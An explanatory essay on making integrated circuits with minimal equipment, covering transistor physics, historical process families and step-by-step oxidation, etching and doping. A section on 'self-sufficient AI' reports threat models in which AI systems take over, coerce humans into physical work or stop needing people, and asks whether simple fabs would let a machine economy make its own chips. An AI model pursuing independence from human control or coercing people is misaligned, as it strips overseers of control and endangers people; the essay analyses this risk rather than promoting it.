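# Making integrated circuits with minimal means, and how much computing a machine economy could get from them

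## What a chip is, and why a simple way to make one matters

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of semiconductor, nearly always silicon, that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. Chips do the computing in telephones, cars, factory machinery and the data centres that run AI systems. Almost all of them come from very large fabs, the plants where companies make chips. A handful come from small fabs, such as a garage, a student laboratory or a compact production line without a cleanroom. The people who run these small fabs make working chips with methods close to those of the 1960s and 1970s.

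Hobbyists and teachers are interested in how far such methods can go, but the question also matters to an argument about AI risk. AI systems run on chips and currently depend on people to make those chips. If a much simpler industry could supply them, machines might one day make chips without people.

### The transistor as a switch

Most transistors in a digital chip act as switches. The relevant kind here is the field-effect transistor, in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between two others.

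Pure silicon conducts poorly because nearly all of its outer electrons are tied up in the bonds between atoms. Chipmakers change this by doping the silicon, which means adding a small amount of another element. An atom of phosphorus or arsenic has one more outer electron than the bonds need, and this spare electron can carry current. Silicon doped this way is called n-type. An atom of boron has one electron too few, which leaves a gap, or hole, that moves through the crystal much as a positive charge would. Silicon doped with boron is called p-type. The junction where the two types meet forms a diode, which lets current through in only one direction.

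An n-channel transistor has a body of p-type silicon containing two n-type regions, the source and the drain, a short distance apart. Current between them would have to cross two junctions that face opposite ways, so one always blocks it. A thin film of silicon dioxide, a very good insulator, covers the gap. The gate, a metal or polysilicon conductor, sits on top of the film (polysilicon is silicon in many small crystals, here heavily doped). Abraham (2020), in *Transistors, Fabrication, Layout*, a course lecture at the University of Texas at Austin, compares this stack to a capacitor. A positive voltage puts positive charge on the gate. The charge cannot cross the oxide, but it attracts electrons to the surface of the silicon underneath. At a high enough voltage, that surface layer behaves like n-type silicon and forms a channel from source to drain, which turns the transistor on. When the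 voltage drops, the channel disappears.

The oxide must let the electric field through but block current, which is why Abraham counts growing it among the most critical steps in the process. In the modern processes the lecture covers, the oxide is less than 2 nanometres (nm) thick, or a few layers of atoms.

A p-channel transistor swaps the two kinds of doping, so a low gate voltage turns it on instead of a high one. Engineers call a process PMOS if it makes only p-channel transistors, NMOS if it makes only n-channel ones, and CMOS if it makes both. The simplest CMOS circuit, the inverter, uses one of each. The p-channel transistor connects the output to the power supply, the n-channel transistor connects it to ground, and both gates take the same input. A high input turns on the n-channel transistor and pulls the output low, while a low input does the reverse. Adding two more transistors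 makes a NAND gate, whose output goes low only when both of its inputs are high, and designers can build any digital logic out of NAND gates. So a workshop can in principle make a computer if it can do two difficult things, which are to make one kind of switch reliably and to wire up enough copies of it.

### Building a chip in layers

A fab forms all of a chip's transistors in place on a wafer, a thin polished disc sliced from a large silicon crystal, rather than assembling them from separate pieces. It does this by repeating four operations: adding a layer of material, printing a pattern on it, etching away the parts that the pattern leaves exposed, and doping the silicon where its electrical properties need to change.

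To dope only one small patch of a wafer, a fab first heats the wafer to between 900 and 1,200 °C in oxygen or steam to grow a layer of silicon dioxide on the surface. The next step is photolithography. A technician spins a light-sensitive film called photoresist over the oxide and shines ultraviolet light on it through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. In the most common type of resist, the light makes the exposed areas soluble, and a developer washes them off. Hydrofluoric acid then dissolves the oxide where the resist is gone. The technician strips the remaining resist and puts the wafer in a furnace with a gas that contains the dopant, which enters the bare silicon but not the areas under oxide. Industrial fabs have mostly replaced the furnace step with ion implantation, in which a machine fires charged dopant atoms into the surface.

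Much the same cycle, with other materials and often without the doping, makes the rest of the chip: the gates, the holes through the insulation where wires touch the transistors, and the wires. Every new pattern has to line up with the ones below it. At the end, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into dies, each one chip's worth of silicon. A wafer of the usual industrial size, 300 mm across, can hold from a few dozen to several thousand dies (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*).

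The number of patterned layers is a fair first measure of a process's complexity. Sam Zeloof used four masks to make a working chip at home in 2018, according to Hackaday's *More Details On That First Home Made Lithographically Produced IC* (2018). A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced lithography machines. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* puts the newest processes at about a thousand steps.

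Feature size is the smallest width that a process can reliably make, in micrometres (µm) or nanometres (nm). In a simple transistor it is usually the length of the gate, and so the distance from source to drain. The industry names each generation of processes, called a node, after such a length, but the names no longer match any measurable dimension. WikiChip Fuse reports that neighbouring gates are 48 nm apart in one version of the "3 nm" process from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

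A mature node is an older commercial generation, here 28 nm and larger. US law uses the same cutoff for logic chips. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Legacy semiconductor* section covers those of the 28 nm generation or older, and the Commerce Department treats "legacy" and "mature-node" as synonyms. The word "mature" can mislead, because a 28 nm fab is still a large industrial plant, and a gate 28 nm long is about 350 times shorter than the 10 µm gates that home chipmakers make.

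Yield is the share of finished chips that work. One speck of dust can ruin a chip, so industrial fabs filter their air until it is about 10,000 times cleaner than outside air, according to ASML. They still lose a sizable share of the chips they make. Jones (2023), in *IEDM 2022*, cites talk of early yields of 60% to 80% for TSMC's 3 nm process, and says these are generally considered good.

### Ten micrometres and three nanometres

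Intel made the 4004, the first commercial microprocessor, with a 10 µm process. It went on sale in 1971 with 2,300 transistors on a 12 mm² die, according to the Computer History Museum's *Intel's Microprocessor*. Intel says its narrowest lines were about a tenth as wide as a human hair. Hackaday's *The Zeloof Z2 Intergrated Circuit Has 100 Transistors* (2021) reports that Zeloof also used a 10 µm process to make his second chip, an array of 100 transistors, in a garage.

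Rubin is at the other end. It is the 2026 data-centre chip from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI processors, and has 336 billion transistors on two dies. TSMC makes it on a 3 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Each die is around 800 square millimetres, about the largest anyone can make, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. Dividing area by transistor count gives the last two rows below.

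| | Intel 4004 (1971) | NVIDIA Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 10 µm | "3 nm" |
| Transistors | 2,300 | 336 billion |
| Silicon area | 12 mm² | about 1,600 mm² |
| Transistors per mm² | about 190 | about 210 million |
| Silicon per transistor, with its share of wiring | about 5,200 µm² | about 0.005 µm² |

Each transistor on the 4004 takes up a square about 72 µm on a side. On Rubin the square is about 69 nm on a side, roughly a thousand times smaller in each direction and a million times smaller in area. At the 4004's density, one Rubin's transistors would cover about 1,750 square metres of silicon. That is about 865,000 of the two-inch wafers on which Intel made the 4004, even if every transistor worked and no silicon was wasted at the edges.

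This arithmetic is rough, since density depends on the circuit as well as the process. It also understates the gap in computing, because smaller transistors generally switch faster and use less energy each time.

### Self-sufficient AI

The link between small fabs and AI risk is the idea of a self-sufficient AI population, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, and the physical infrastructure they rely on, that could keep making more copies of the AIs indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a later conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, discussed what that infrastructure would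 have to include: factories, mines, fabs, and robots to operate them all. Lee expects the milestone decades later than Cotra does, if it comes at all.

The definition requires much more than capable software. Cotra separates staying alive from growing. To stay alive, the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace their power plants, buildings and chips. To grow, they could at first make their code more efficient and run more copies on the same hardware, but those gains would run out, and then they would need new chips. The milestone also depends on what people have built and handed over. An AI system might be able to run a power station through robots and still fail the test because nobody had produced the robots or handed over the power stations. In a self-sufficient machine economy, the physical side of the same idea, AI-run machines maintain and multiply themselves without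 human labour.

Cotra chose this milestone because it bears on human extinction. AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would stop working too. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, writes in a list of possible meanings of "advanced AI" that once AI can get its own power, hardware and other supplies without human help, it has no practical reason to keep people around.

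People may not be safe even while AI still needs them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep control while humans still did key physical jobs, perhaps under coercion. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on the work of tens of millions of people. In the conversation with Lee, Cotra argued that the nature of the danger changes once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, because a small group of coerced or willing helpers would then be enough.

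Chipmaking looks like the hardest part of the economy for AI to take over. If AI needs today's chip industry, it depends on the people who run that industry. Lee suggested in a thought experiment that if everyone who works in semiconductors disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten and belongs to people who know the right settings for one particular machine. Cotra replied that AI systems might have learned these jobs already, since there is money in automating them, or might be good enough at learning to work things out by trial and error. Cotra assumed in both answers that AI would have to master the modern fab. But if a far simpler industry would do, with fewer machines, fewer materials and less unwritten knowledge, then AI depends on those people less than it seems to,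 and losing the advanced fabs would set a machine economy back without ending it.

### Three questions

Whether a simpler industry would do is really three questions, and the evidence on each is of a different kind.

Zeloof showed that simple chips can be made in a garage, but an array of 100 transistors is far simpler than a processor. The 4004 needed 2,300 transistors on one die, and nearly all of them had to work. The usefulness of a crude process depends on how large a circuit it can make before faults ruin too many of the chips, and on how many working chips it can make in a week.

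A garage fab that buys its wafers, chemicals and second-hand instruments from the existing industry simplifies only the last stage of chipmaking. It also matters whether a machine economy can make everything the garage buys, down to the pure silicon and the photoresist. Engineers use the term closure for the share of its own parts and supplies that a production system can make.

Whether the resulting computing is enough depends on the job. Many chips do simple jobs, and a chip that times a motor or reads a sensor may need only a few thousand transistors. In a US government survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, the average car contained more than 1,700 chips. A machine economy needs chips for AI as well as for motor control, and a large AI model runs on processors like Rubin, often many at a time.

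The three can't be settled separately, because they all depend on feature size. A 10 µm process needs the least from its suppliers but yields the least computing per wafer. A mature node such as 28 nm yields many thousands of times more, but it requires much of the equipment and purity that the simple fab was meant to avoid. Showing that a machine economy could rely on simple chips would mean finding a single process, at one feature size, that machines could run and supply by themselves and that gave them enough computing to do it.

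## Choosing the simplest process that gives useful circuits

A small fab has to choose what kind of transistor to make, as well as a feature size. The industry has used five main families of process for digital chips, starting with bipolar logic in 1961 and ending with CMOS, which took over in the 1980s. The second family, metal-gate PMOS, was simpler than the first and is still close to the simplest process that can make a useful circuit.

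The number of masks roughly indicates how much work a process takes, because each mask adds many steps. In *NMOS-Depletion Mode Process for EE410*, Shulaker and Park list nine operations for a single masked doping step in Stanford University's teaching fab, from drying the wafer in an oven to the last acid clean. But the number of masks doesn't reflect the equipment needed, and a process with few masks may still depend on a machine that a workshop can neither build nor buy.

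### Micrologic and the Apollo computer

In March 1961, Fairchild Semiconductor announced its first Micrologic chip, a flip-flop circuit that stores one bit. Five more circuits, including a simple gate, followed in October, according to the Computer History Museum's *1960*. These chips used bipolar rather than field-effect transistors. A bipolar transistor has three layers of silicon, usually n-type, p-type and n-type, and a small current into the middle layer lets a much larger one flow between the outer two.

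In a Micrologic gate, each input drives its own transistor, and all the transistors share one resistor to the power supply. Any high input pulls the output low. This is a NOR gate, which, like the NAND gate, is enough on its own to build any digital logic.

The bipolar structure needs extra doping steps. The middle and top layers need one each, and the fab also has to dope a wall around every transistor, because neighbouring transistors would otherwise share a bottom layer. With contact holes and metal, the process needs five masks, or six in the standard process that followed. A furnace and a metal evaporator can do all of these steps, but the middle layer has to be very thin, and its thickness is the difference between the depths of two separate dopings. The chips ran on about 3 to 4 volts. Electronic Design's *Fairchild's First Silicon Integrated Digital Circuits* gives an average of 30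 milliwatts (mW) per circuit.

Chips that held this little were enough to build the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft. An earlier version, built from transistors and magnetic cores, had filled six refrigerator-sized cabinets in 1962, according to the Computer History Museum's *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*. Eldon Hall, who led the hardware design at MIT, switched to integrated circuits and chose a single type, the three-input NOR gate. All About Circuits' *One Giant Leap for Engineering Kind* explains that Hall wanted to limit the number of parts the team had to prove reliable. Two NOR gates, each feeding its output to the other, make a latch that stores one bit. *A computer built from NOR gates* (2019) shows how the designers built the machine's registers from these latches.

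The Apollo Guidance Computer used 5,000 NOR chips, according to *Fairchild Micrologic* (2017). At three transistors each, that is about 15,000 transistors, more than six times as many as in the Intel 4004. A fab that makes only small circuits can therefore contribute to a capable computer, provided that someone wires thousands of them together. The NASA Office of Logic Design's *AGC NOR Gate Specifications* describes a later version of the chip with two gates in one package. The project as a whole needed 200,000 Micrologic circuits and was the largest user of integrated circuits through 1965, according to the Computer History Museum.

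### Metal-gate PMOS and its high voltage

Field-effect transistors shortened the process. They need one doping step instead of the four in a standard bipolar process, and they need no walls between them because the junctions around each source and drain stop current from leaking through the wafer to the next transistor. At the same manufacturing precision, a field-effect transistor took up about a tenth of the area of a bipolar one.

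Four masks are enough to make MOS circuits with metal gates. They define, in turn, the source and drain, the area of thin oxide under the gate, the contact holes, and the metal that serves as both gates and wires. UC Santa Barbara's *Introduction to NMOS Processing*, a handout for a student laboratory, describes the n-channel version, which also takes three oxidations, one furnace doping and one evaporation of aluminium. The p-channel version starts with an n-type wafer and uses boron as the dopant.

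General Microelectronics introduced the first commercial product of this kind in 1964. It was a shift register, a row of storage cells that pass bits along, and it stored 20 bits in 120 p-channel transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *1964*. The Old Calculator Museum gives the die as 0.041 inches square, or just over 1 mm on each side, which gives about 110 transistors per mm². The 4004, introduced seven years later, had about 190 per mm².

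Manufacturers started with p-channel transistors because of sodium, which is in sweat, glass and many chemicals. Sodium ions carry a positive charge and drift through hot oxide. They attract electrons under the gate of an n-channel transistor, and enough sodium will keep the transistor on permanently. Sodium makes a p-channel transistor harder to turn on, but the transistor still turns off. Shulaker and Park warn students that one fingerprint holds enough sodium to ruin every gate on a wafer.

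PMOS avoided that failure but needed a high supply voltage. The threshold, the gate voltage at which a channel forms, depends partly on how much charge the gate must draw to the silicon surface. Positive charge trapped in the oxide adds to it in a p-channel transistor, and so does the small voltage that arises wherever aluminium faces n-type silicon across an oxide. For an oxide 100 nm thick on a lightly doped wafer (10¹⁵ dopant atoms per cubic centimetre), textbook values give roughly:

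- 1.0 V to form the channel
- 0.9 V to cancel trapped charge, at 2 × 10¹¹ charges per square centimetre
- 0.2 V for the aluminium

The total is 2.1 V. Early production oxides often held more trapped charge, and thresholds of around 4 V were common.

The supply voltage has to be several times the threshold voltage. Good resistors take up a lot of silicon, so designers replaced the resistor in each logic gate with another p-channel transistor, the load, and kept it switched on by connecting its gate to the supply. The load stops conducting when the output comes within one threshold of the supply voltage, so the output loses part of its swing. Current through a transistor also rises roughly with the square of the voltage beyond the threshold, so the circuit is very slow if this excess is small. Early PMOS chips typically ran on 24 to 28 V.

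### The silicon gate and the Intel 4004

Aluminium was also the wrong gate material for small, fast transistors. It melts at 660 °C, well below the temperature of a doping furnace, so the gate has to be added after the source and drain are finished. If the gate mask is slightly misaligned, part of the gap between the source and drain has no gate above it and the transistor will not turn on. Designers allowed for this by making the gate overlap the source and drain.

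Each overlap is an unwanted capacitor that the circuit has to charge every time it switches. If the gap is 10 µm long and the designer allows 3 µm of overlap at each end, the overlaps add 60% to the gate's capacitance. The overlap with the drain has about twice the effect expected from its area, because the drain and gate voltages move in opposite directions.

Polysilicon survives the furnace, so a fab can form the gate first and use it as the mask for doping. The source and drain then end where the gate begins, an arrangement called a self-aligned gate. Some dopant still spreads sideways under the gate's edges, but the gate no longer has to overlap the source and drain by enough to allow for a misplaced mask. Heavily p-type polysilicon also lowers the threshold voltage. Its built-in voltage relative to the wafer helps to form the channel by about 0.9 V, whereas aluminium's hinders it by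 0.2 V, so the threshold in the example above falls from about 2.1 V to 1 V.

Federico Faggin and Tom Klein developed the method into a commercial process at Fairchild. Their 1969 paper, *A faster generation of MOS devices with low thresholds*, reported thresholds as low as 0.4 V, three times the speed and up to half the area, with no extra masks. They were promoting their employer's product, but the comparison was fair because Fairchild had made the same signal-switching chip with both metal and silicon gates. Elektor's *The Birth of the Microprocessor* reports that the silicon-gate version was four times as fast as the metal-gate one, with a tenth of the leakage. For memory chips, the Computer History Museum's *1968* reports three to five times the speed in half the area.

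A small fab has to add a way to deposit polysilicon, usually a furnace tube fed with silane, a gas that can catch fire on contact with air. The polysilicon provides a second layer of wiring, because polysilicon lines can pass underneath the aluminium ones.

Intel used a silicon-gate PMOS process for the 4004. According to Faggin, Hoff and colleagues in *History of 4004*, the chip needed six mask layers, one of them only for a coating against scratches. Another was for buried contacts, which join polysilicon directly to doped silicon instead of through the metal layer. Buried contacts saved so much space that the designers considered them essential to fitting the processor on a die Intel could manufacture. They were also easy to get wrong. When the first 4004 wafers arrived at the end of December 1970, none of the chips Faggin tested worked, and within half an hour he found that someone had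 skipped the buried-contact step. The next run, in January, worked apart from two minor bugs.

The 4004 ran on 15 V and used 1 watt (W), according to WikiChip. WikiChip counts 2,250 transistors where its designers say approximately 2,300.

### NMOS with depletion loads and the MOS 6502

Electrons move through silicon two and a half to three times as easily as holes do, so an n-channel transistor passes more current than a p-channel one of the same size. By the early 1970s manufacturers could control sodium contamination well enough to make n-channel circuits. They then improved these circuits by using a depletion-mode transistor as the load. Extra doping in its channel lets it conduct even with no voltage between gate and source, so it pulls the output all the way up to the supply voltage, and a single 5 V supply is enough.

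The two kinds of n-channel transistor need different channel doping, which requires one more mask. Manufacturers used an ion implanter for this step because a furnace could not control such a light dose well enough. With this mask added to the 4004's six, a processor with buried contacts and a protective coating needs seven.

The best-known chip from this family is perhaps the MOS Technology 6502 of 1975, the processor in several early home computers. Maddison's *IC Fabrication* (2022) lists it with 4,528 transistors on 21 mm², in an 8 µm process. That is about 216 transistors per mm², only slightly denser than the 4004. Its users gained more from the simpler power supply and faster transistors.

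### Idle power, and what CMOS does about it

A weakness of both PMOS and NMOS logic is that a gate can draw current even when its inputs aren't changing, because its load always conducts. In an NMOS gate, current flows from the supply through the load and the switching transistors to ground for as long as the output is low. When the output is high, the switching transistors are off, so no steady current flows.

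In an NMOS chip with a 5 V supply and loads that each pass 0.1 milliamps, a gate with a low output uses 5 V × 0.1 mA, or 0.5 mW. If the chip has 1,000 gates and half their outputs are low at any moment, it uses 500 × 0.5 mW, or 0.25 W, when idle. Weaker loads would reduce this power but slow the chip down. At 0.1 mA, a load takes 50 nanoseconds to raise a typical wire, with a capacitance of 1 picofarad, by 5 V. Loads with a tenth of the current would cut the idle power to 0.025 W but take 500 nanoseconds.

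A CMOS gate has no load that is always on. In the inverter, a steady input keeps one of the two transistors off, so only a tiny leakage current flows from supply to ground. C. T. Sah and Frank Wanlass of Fairchild presented the idea in 1963, and the Computer History Museum's *1963* says that such circuits drew close to zero power in standby. The first demonstration inverter used a few nanowatts. At 3 nanowatts per gate, 1,000 idle gates would use 3 microwatts, about 1/80,000 of the NMOS chip's power.

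The advantage shrinks when the chip is running, because CMOS still has to charge its wires. If a tenth of the gates switch in each cycle of a 1 MHz clock, with the same wires and voltage, the chip uses another 2.5 mW, which is still a hundredth of what the NMOS version uses when idle.

In exchange, CMOS needs a longer process and more transistors. N-channel and p-channel transistors need differently doped silicon underneath them, but a wafer comes with only one kind of doping. The fab therefore has to convert part of the surface to the other kind before making the transistors, as the University of Kiel's *Integrated CMOS Technology* explains. These converted regions, called wells, need room around them. Every input also drives two transistors, so a three-input NOR gate takes six, compared with four in NMOS. RCA introduced a general-purpose CMOS family in 1968, according to the Semiconductor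 History Museum of Japan's *CMOS general-purpose logic ICs appear*, but slow circuits held back wider use for years. Later versions solved the speed problem but needed many more steps. *CMOS Technology* (1999), a set of Stanford course notes, describes a then-modern process with 16 masks and more than 100 steps.

The table compares the five families, with idle power given for 1,000 gates. The NMOS and CMOS figures come from the calculation above. The silicon-gate PMOS figure is the 4004's total power scaled up, assuming three transistors per gate. Metal-gate PMOS gates used milliwatts each. Micrologic's average included circuits more complex than a single gate, so its figure is probably too high.

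| Process | Masks | Equipment beyond a furnace, evaporator and wet chemicals | Supply | Idle power | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar (Micrologic, 1961) | 5–6 | none | 3–4 V | up to 30 W | roughly a tenth of MOS |
| Metal-gate PMOS (shift register, 1964) | 4 | none | 24–28 V | a few watts | 110 |
| Silicon-gate PMOS (4004, 1971) | 4–6 | polysilicon deposition | 15 V | about 1.3 W | 190 |
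| Depletion-load NMOS (6502, 1975) | about 7 | polysilicon deposition, ion implanter | 5 V | 0.25 W | 216 |
| CMOS | 7 in a teaching fab, 16 in industry by 1999 | as for NMOS, plus wells | 3–15 V | a few microwatts | below NMOS at the same feature size |

The density column mixes different circuits and feature sizes, and a shift register is much easier to pack tightly than a processor. The column shows only that the densities of all the early MOS processes were within about a factor of two of one another.

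### Stanford's return to NMOS

Stanford's chipmaking course, EE410, taught a CMOS process until 2015. The next year it switched to NMOS with depletion loads, according to the Stanford Nanofabrication Facility. In *A quick turnaround device process*, Shulaker and Park set out to complete the whole sequence in under five days so that students could do more of the work themselves.

| Operation | Old CMOS process | New NMOS process |
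|---|---|---|
| Patterned layers | 7 | 5 |
| Ion implantations | 4 | 3 |
| Depositions | 4 | 1 |
| Furnace steps | 4 | 1 |
| Contact-hole etches | 1 | 1 |

The new count excludes a preliminary mask that prints alignment marks. Most of the reduction comes from omitting p-channel transistors, polysilicon and field oxide, the thick insulation that normally separates transistors and lies under the wires. The process uses a single oxide film, 30 nm thick, for every purpose. Chipmakers usually implant through a temporary oxide, then strip it and form a clean one for the gate. The Stanford students implant through the final oxide and repair the damage by heating the wafer to 1,050 °C for 15 seconds.

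Circuit quality suffers in several ways. The chips draw current while idle, as all NMOS chips do. One of the two kinds of transistor has no threshold implant, so the wafer's doping sets its threshold. Shulaker and Park accept this "at the cost of circuit performance (though not functionality)". The missing field oxide probably slows the circuits more. A wire over 30 nm of oxide has about 20 times the capacitance to the silicon below that it would have over the 600 nm or so in the Santa Barbara process. By 2019 the course was using a mask set named after LOCOS, the standard method of growing field oxide, which suggests that the staff had decided the thick layer was worth the extra steps.

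The metal gate is also not self-aligned, but this matters little at Stanford, whose ASML lithography machine aligns each layer to within about 50 nm, so the gate needs very little overlap. A workshop that aligns masks by eye under a microscope would need overlaps of several micrometres. Stanford also sends its wafers to an outside firm for all three implantations. The process is short partly because it relies on very good equipment, and copying its five masks without the lithography machine and the implanter would give a much worse result.

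### Which process to choose

For a fab with a furnace, a metal evaporator and wet chemicals, the best choice is metal-gate MOS with four masks and one kind of transistor. PMOS is safer to start with, because chips from a contaminated furnace will need more voltage but still switch. The Santa Barbara course shows that the same equipment can make n-channel transistors, though its handout requires separate tools for the oxidation furnace to keep impurities out. A fab can check whether it is clean enough for NMOS by heating a finished transistor to about 200 °C with a voltage on the gate and measuring the threshold voltage before and after. If the threshold has moved, the oxide probably contains sodium. Once the threshold stays the same, the fab can switch to NMOS, which gives faster circuits with the same number of masks.

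A silicon gate is the best first upgrade for a workshop that can handle silane safely, because it makes circuits faster and smaller and lowers their supply voltage without requiring another mask. It helps most where alignment is poor. Until the workshop has an implanter to make depletion loads, ordinary transistors can serve as loads, though the circuits will need a higher supply voltage and switch more slowly.

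Circuit size alone is a weaker reason to use CMOS. Intel still used NMOS in 1982 for its 80286 processor, which had 134,000 transistors by Maddison's count, and faults will probably limit the size of a small fab's circuits long before heat does. The case for CMOS is strongest where power is scarce. A machine with a motor can easily supply the 0.25 W that a 1,000-gate NMOS controller draws, but the same controller would drain a 10 watt-hour battery in 40 hours. With CMOS, a remote sensor that spends nearly all its time waiting could run for years on that battery, so the wells and extra masks are worth adding for that kind of job.

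## Making the transistors, step by step

Students at UC Santa Barbara run a four-mask NMOS process that needs no polysilicon or ion implanter, so a small fab can follow it almost as written. Zeloof used the same four patterns for his 2018 p-channel chip. In *Second IC :)*, he counts 66 operations in a full run, which takes about 12 hours.

### Growing the first oxide

Students at UC Santa Barbara start with a p-type wafer that contains only a little boron. They break it into four pieces, rinse them in solvents, and clean them in "piranha", a mixture of sulphuric acid and hydrogen peroxide. The doping handout, *Phosphorous Predeposition*, specifies five parts acid to one part peroxide. The mixture heats itself to about 80 °C, and ten minutes in it cleans off organic dirt. A dip in dilute hydrofluoric acid then removes the thin oxide that silicon forms in air.

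The pieces go into a tube furnace, a quartz tube with a heater around it. Steam flows through the tube and turns the surface of the silicon into about 500 nm of silicon dioxide. This layer will later keep phosphorus out of everything except the sources and drains.

A commercial tube furnace costs $15,000 or more. UofT Hacker Fab's *Tube Furnace* (2025) describes one that students in Toronto built for about $750 from nichrome wire, firebrick and a quartz tube. It reaches 1,100 °C and stays within 2 °C of its set temperature, though the temperature varies by about ±5 °C along the hot zone. The tube is 50 mm across, so it takes only small wafers or pieces of larger ones. Zeloof supplies the steam by boiling water on a hotplate next to the furnace.

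The oxide grows more slowly as it thickens, because water has to pass through the existing oxide to reach fresh silicon. Bruce Deal and Andrew Grove of Fairchild published the standard equation for this in 1965:

x² + Ax = B(t + τ)

Here x is the thickness of the oxide, t is the time in the furnace, and τ is the time it would have taken to grow any oxide already on the wafer. A and B depend on the temperature, the gas and the orientation of the crystal. While the oxide is thin, the Ax term dominates and the thickness rises in proportion to time. Once the oxide is thick, the x² term dominates and doubling the thickness takes nearly four times as long.

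Hui, Aggarwal and Hsieh (2025), in *Lab Report 1*, an account of a similar NMOS run at Berkeley, use A = 0.4046 µm and B = 0.3005 µm² per hour for steam at 1,000 °C. For half a micrometre on a bare wafer, τ is zero and

t = (0.5² + 0.4046 × 0.5) / 0.3005 = (0.250 + 0.202) / 0.3005 ≈ 1.5 hours

The time depends strongly on temperature. The coefficients in *Class Handout #10* (1999), from a university course on chipmaking, give about 40 minutes for the same oxide at 1,100 °C and nearly five hours at 900 °C. The time also depends on the wafer's crystal orientation. The Berkeley constants are for (100) silicon, the usual cut for MOS transistors. Of the common cuts, (100) oxidises the slowest and (111) the fastest, according to University of Alberta nanoFAB's *Silicon thermal oxidation calculator*. Someone who used the (111) rate by mistake would take the wafer out after about 70 minutes, with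 only some 430 nm of oxide on it.

The equation works well for thick steam-grown oxides. Hui and colleagues calculated 630 nm for their first layer and measured 620 nm. They assumed a temperature of 1,000 °C in the calculation. The temperature in their process log is 1,100 °C, but that would have produced more than 900 nm, so the log is probably wrong.

A small fab can check the oxide's thickness by eye. Light reflecting from the top of the oxide interferes with light reflecting from the bottom, so the colour depends on the thickness, and 500 nm looks blue-green. The colours repeat as the film gets thicker (310 nm and 490 nm are both blue), so a colour chart helps only someone who already knows roughly what thickness to expect. BYU Cleanroom's *Oxide Growth Calculator* is free and includes a chart.

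### Opening windows in the oxide

The first mask defines the sources and drains. Students bake the wafer dry and treat it with HMDS, a chemical that makes the surface repel water so that photoresist sticks to it. They spin on the resist, bake it for a minute at 95 °C, expose it through the mask, and develop it for about 60 seconds. After checking the pattern under a microscope, they use a brief oxygen plasma to burn off any residue in the openings.

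Buffered hydrofluoric acid then dissolves the exposed oxide at about 100 nm a minute. Ammonium fluoride in the mixture keeps the etch rate steady. Students leave the wafer in for 20% longer than the calculated time, about six minutes in all, because a few nanometres of leftover oxide would interfere with the doping. Acetone then removes the resist. The wafer is now blue-green with small mirror-grey windows of bare silicon.

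Zeloof makes a weaker version of the etchant from rust remover and ammonium fluoride. It etches through 600 nm in 20 minutes, about a third as fast as the laboratory mixture. Even weak hydrofluoric acid is dangerous because it passes through skin and damages the tissue underneath, sometimes before it causes any pain.

The main drawback of wet etching is that the acid eats sideways about as fast as downwards, so each edge of a window in 500 nm of oxide moves outwards by roughly half a micrometre. Hui and colleagues found average errors of 0.4 to 1.2 µm in the size of their etched features, depending on the layer. Plasma etching can keep the edges much straighter, but even the small machine used by Hacker Fab, a network of student laboratories that develops open-source chipmaking tools, costs $17,400. Wet etching is good enough for 10 µm features, and a designer can draw the windows slightly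 small to allow for the sideways etching.

### Doping the source and drain

Students stand the wafers in a quartz rack next to solid discs that contain phosphorus and slide the rack into a furnace at 950 °C, taking two minutes over it. At that temperature the discs give off phosphorus pentoxide vapour. University of Illinois' *Phosphorus Predeposition Diffusion* gives the reaction with the silicon:

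2 P₂O₅ + 5 Si → 5 SiO₂ + 4 P

This produces a phosphorus-rich glass on the surface, and phosphorus moves from the glass into the silicon. Once the wafers are hot, they stay in for 15 minutes. Students then remove the glass with dilute hydrofluoric acid, which takes about five minutes. They can tell when the glass is gone because water spreads over glass but beads on bare silicon.

The cheapest substitute for an industrial ion implanter is a liquid that contains the dopant. In the procedure from MIT's *Diffusion* (2026), four or five drops go on the wafer, which spins at 3,000 revolutions per minute for a minute. The wafer then bakes for five minutes at 90 °C and five at 150 °C before going into the furnace at 950 to 1,050 °C. Hacker Fab estimates that a home-built spin coater costs about $200. Zeloof has made his own dopants from phosphoric acid bought online and boric acid sold as cockroach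 killer. MIT warns that concentrated phosphorus sources have often ruined the junctions in its teaching laboratory, and sets a limit of 10²⁰ atoms per cubic centimetre.

The next calculation gives the depth of the junction, where the phosphorus has thinned out until it only equals the boron already in the wafer. While the surface has an unlimited supply of dopant, the concentration at depth x is

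N(x) = N₀ erfc( x / 2√(Dt) )

N₀ is the surface concentration, about 10²¹ atoms per cubic centimetre, which is the most phosphorus that silicon can dissolve. D is the diffusivity, which measures how fast phosphorus spreads. The complementary error function, erfc, starts at 1 and falls steeply towards zero. Santa Barbara's wafers have roughly 10¹⁵ boron atoms per cubic centimetre, so the junction is where erfc has fallen to one millionth, at a depth of about 6.9 × √(Dt).

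At 950 °C, the diffusion coefficient D is about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ cm² per second. Over 15 minutes, √(Dt) is 24 nm, which puts the junction about 0.17 µm deep.

The phosphorus spreads beyond this starting depth every time the wafer goes back into a furnace. The total √(Dt) is the square root of the sum of D × t over all the steps. Santa Barbara's process has two more oxidations. If they take 24 minutes and about an hour at 1,000 °C, where D is four times as high, the total √(Dt) rises to about 0.12 µm. The multiplier hardly changes, so the junction ends up about 0.8 µm deep. The real depth is probably greater, since phosphorus diffuses faster at high concentrations.

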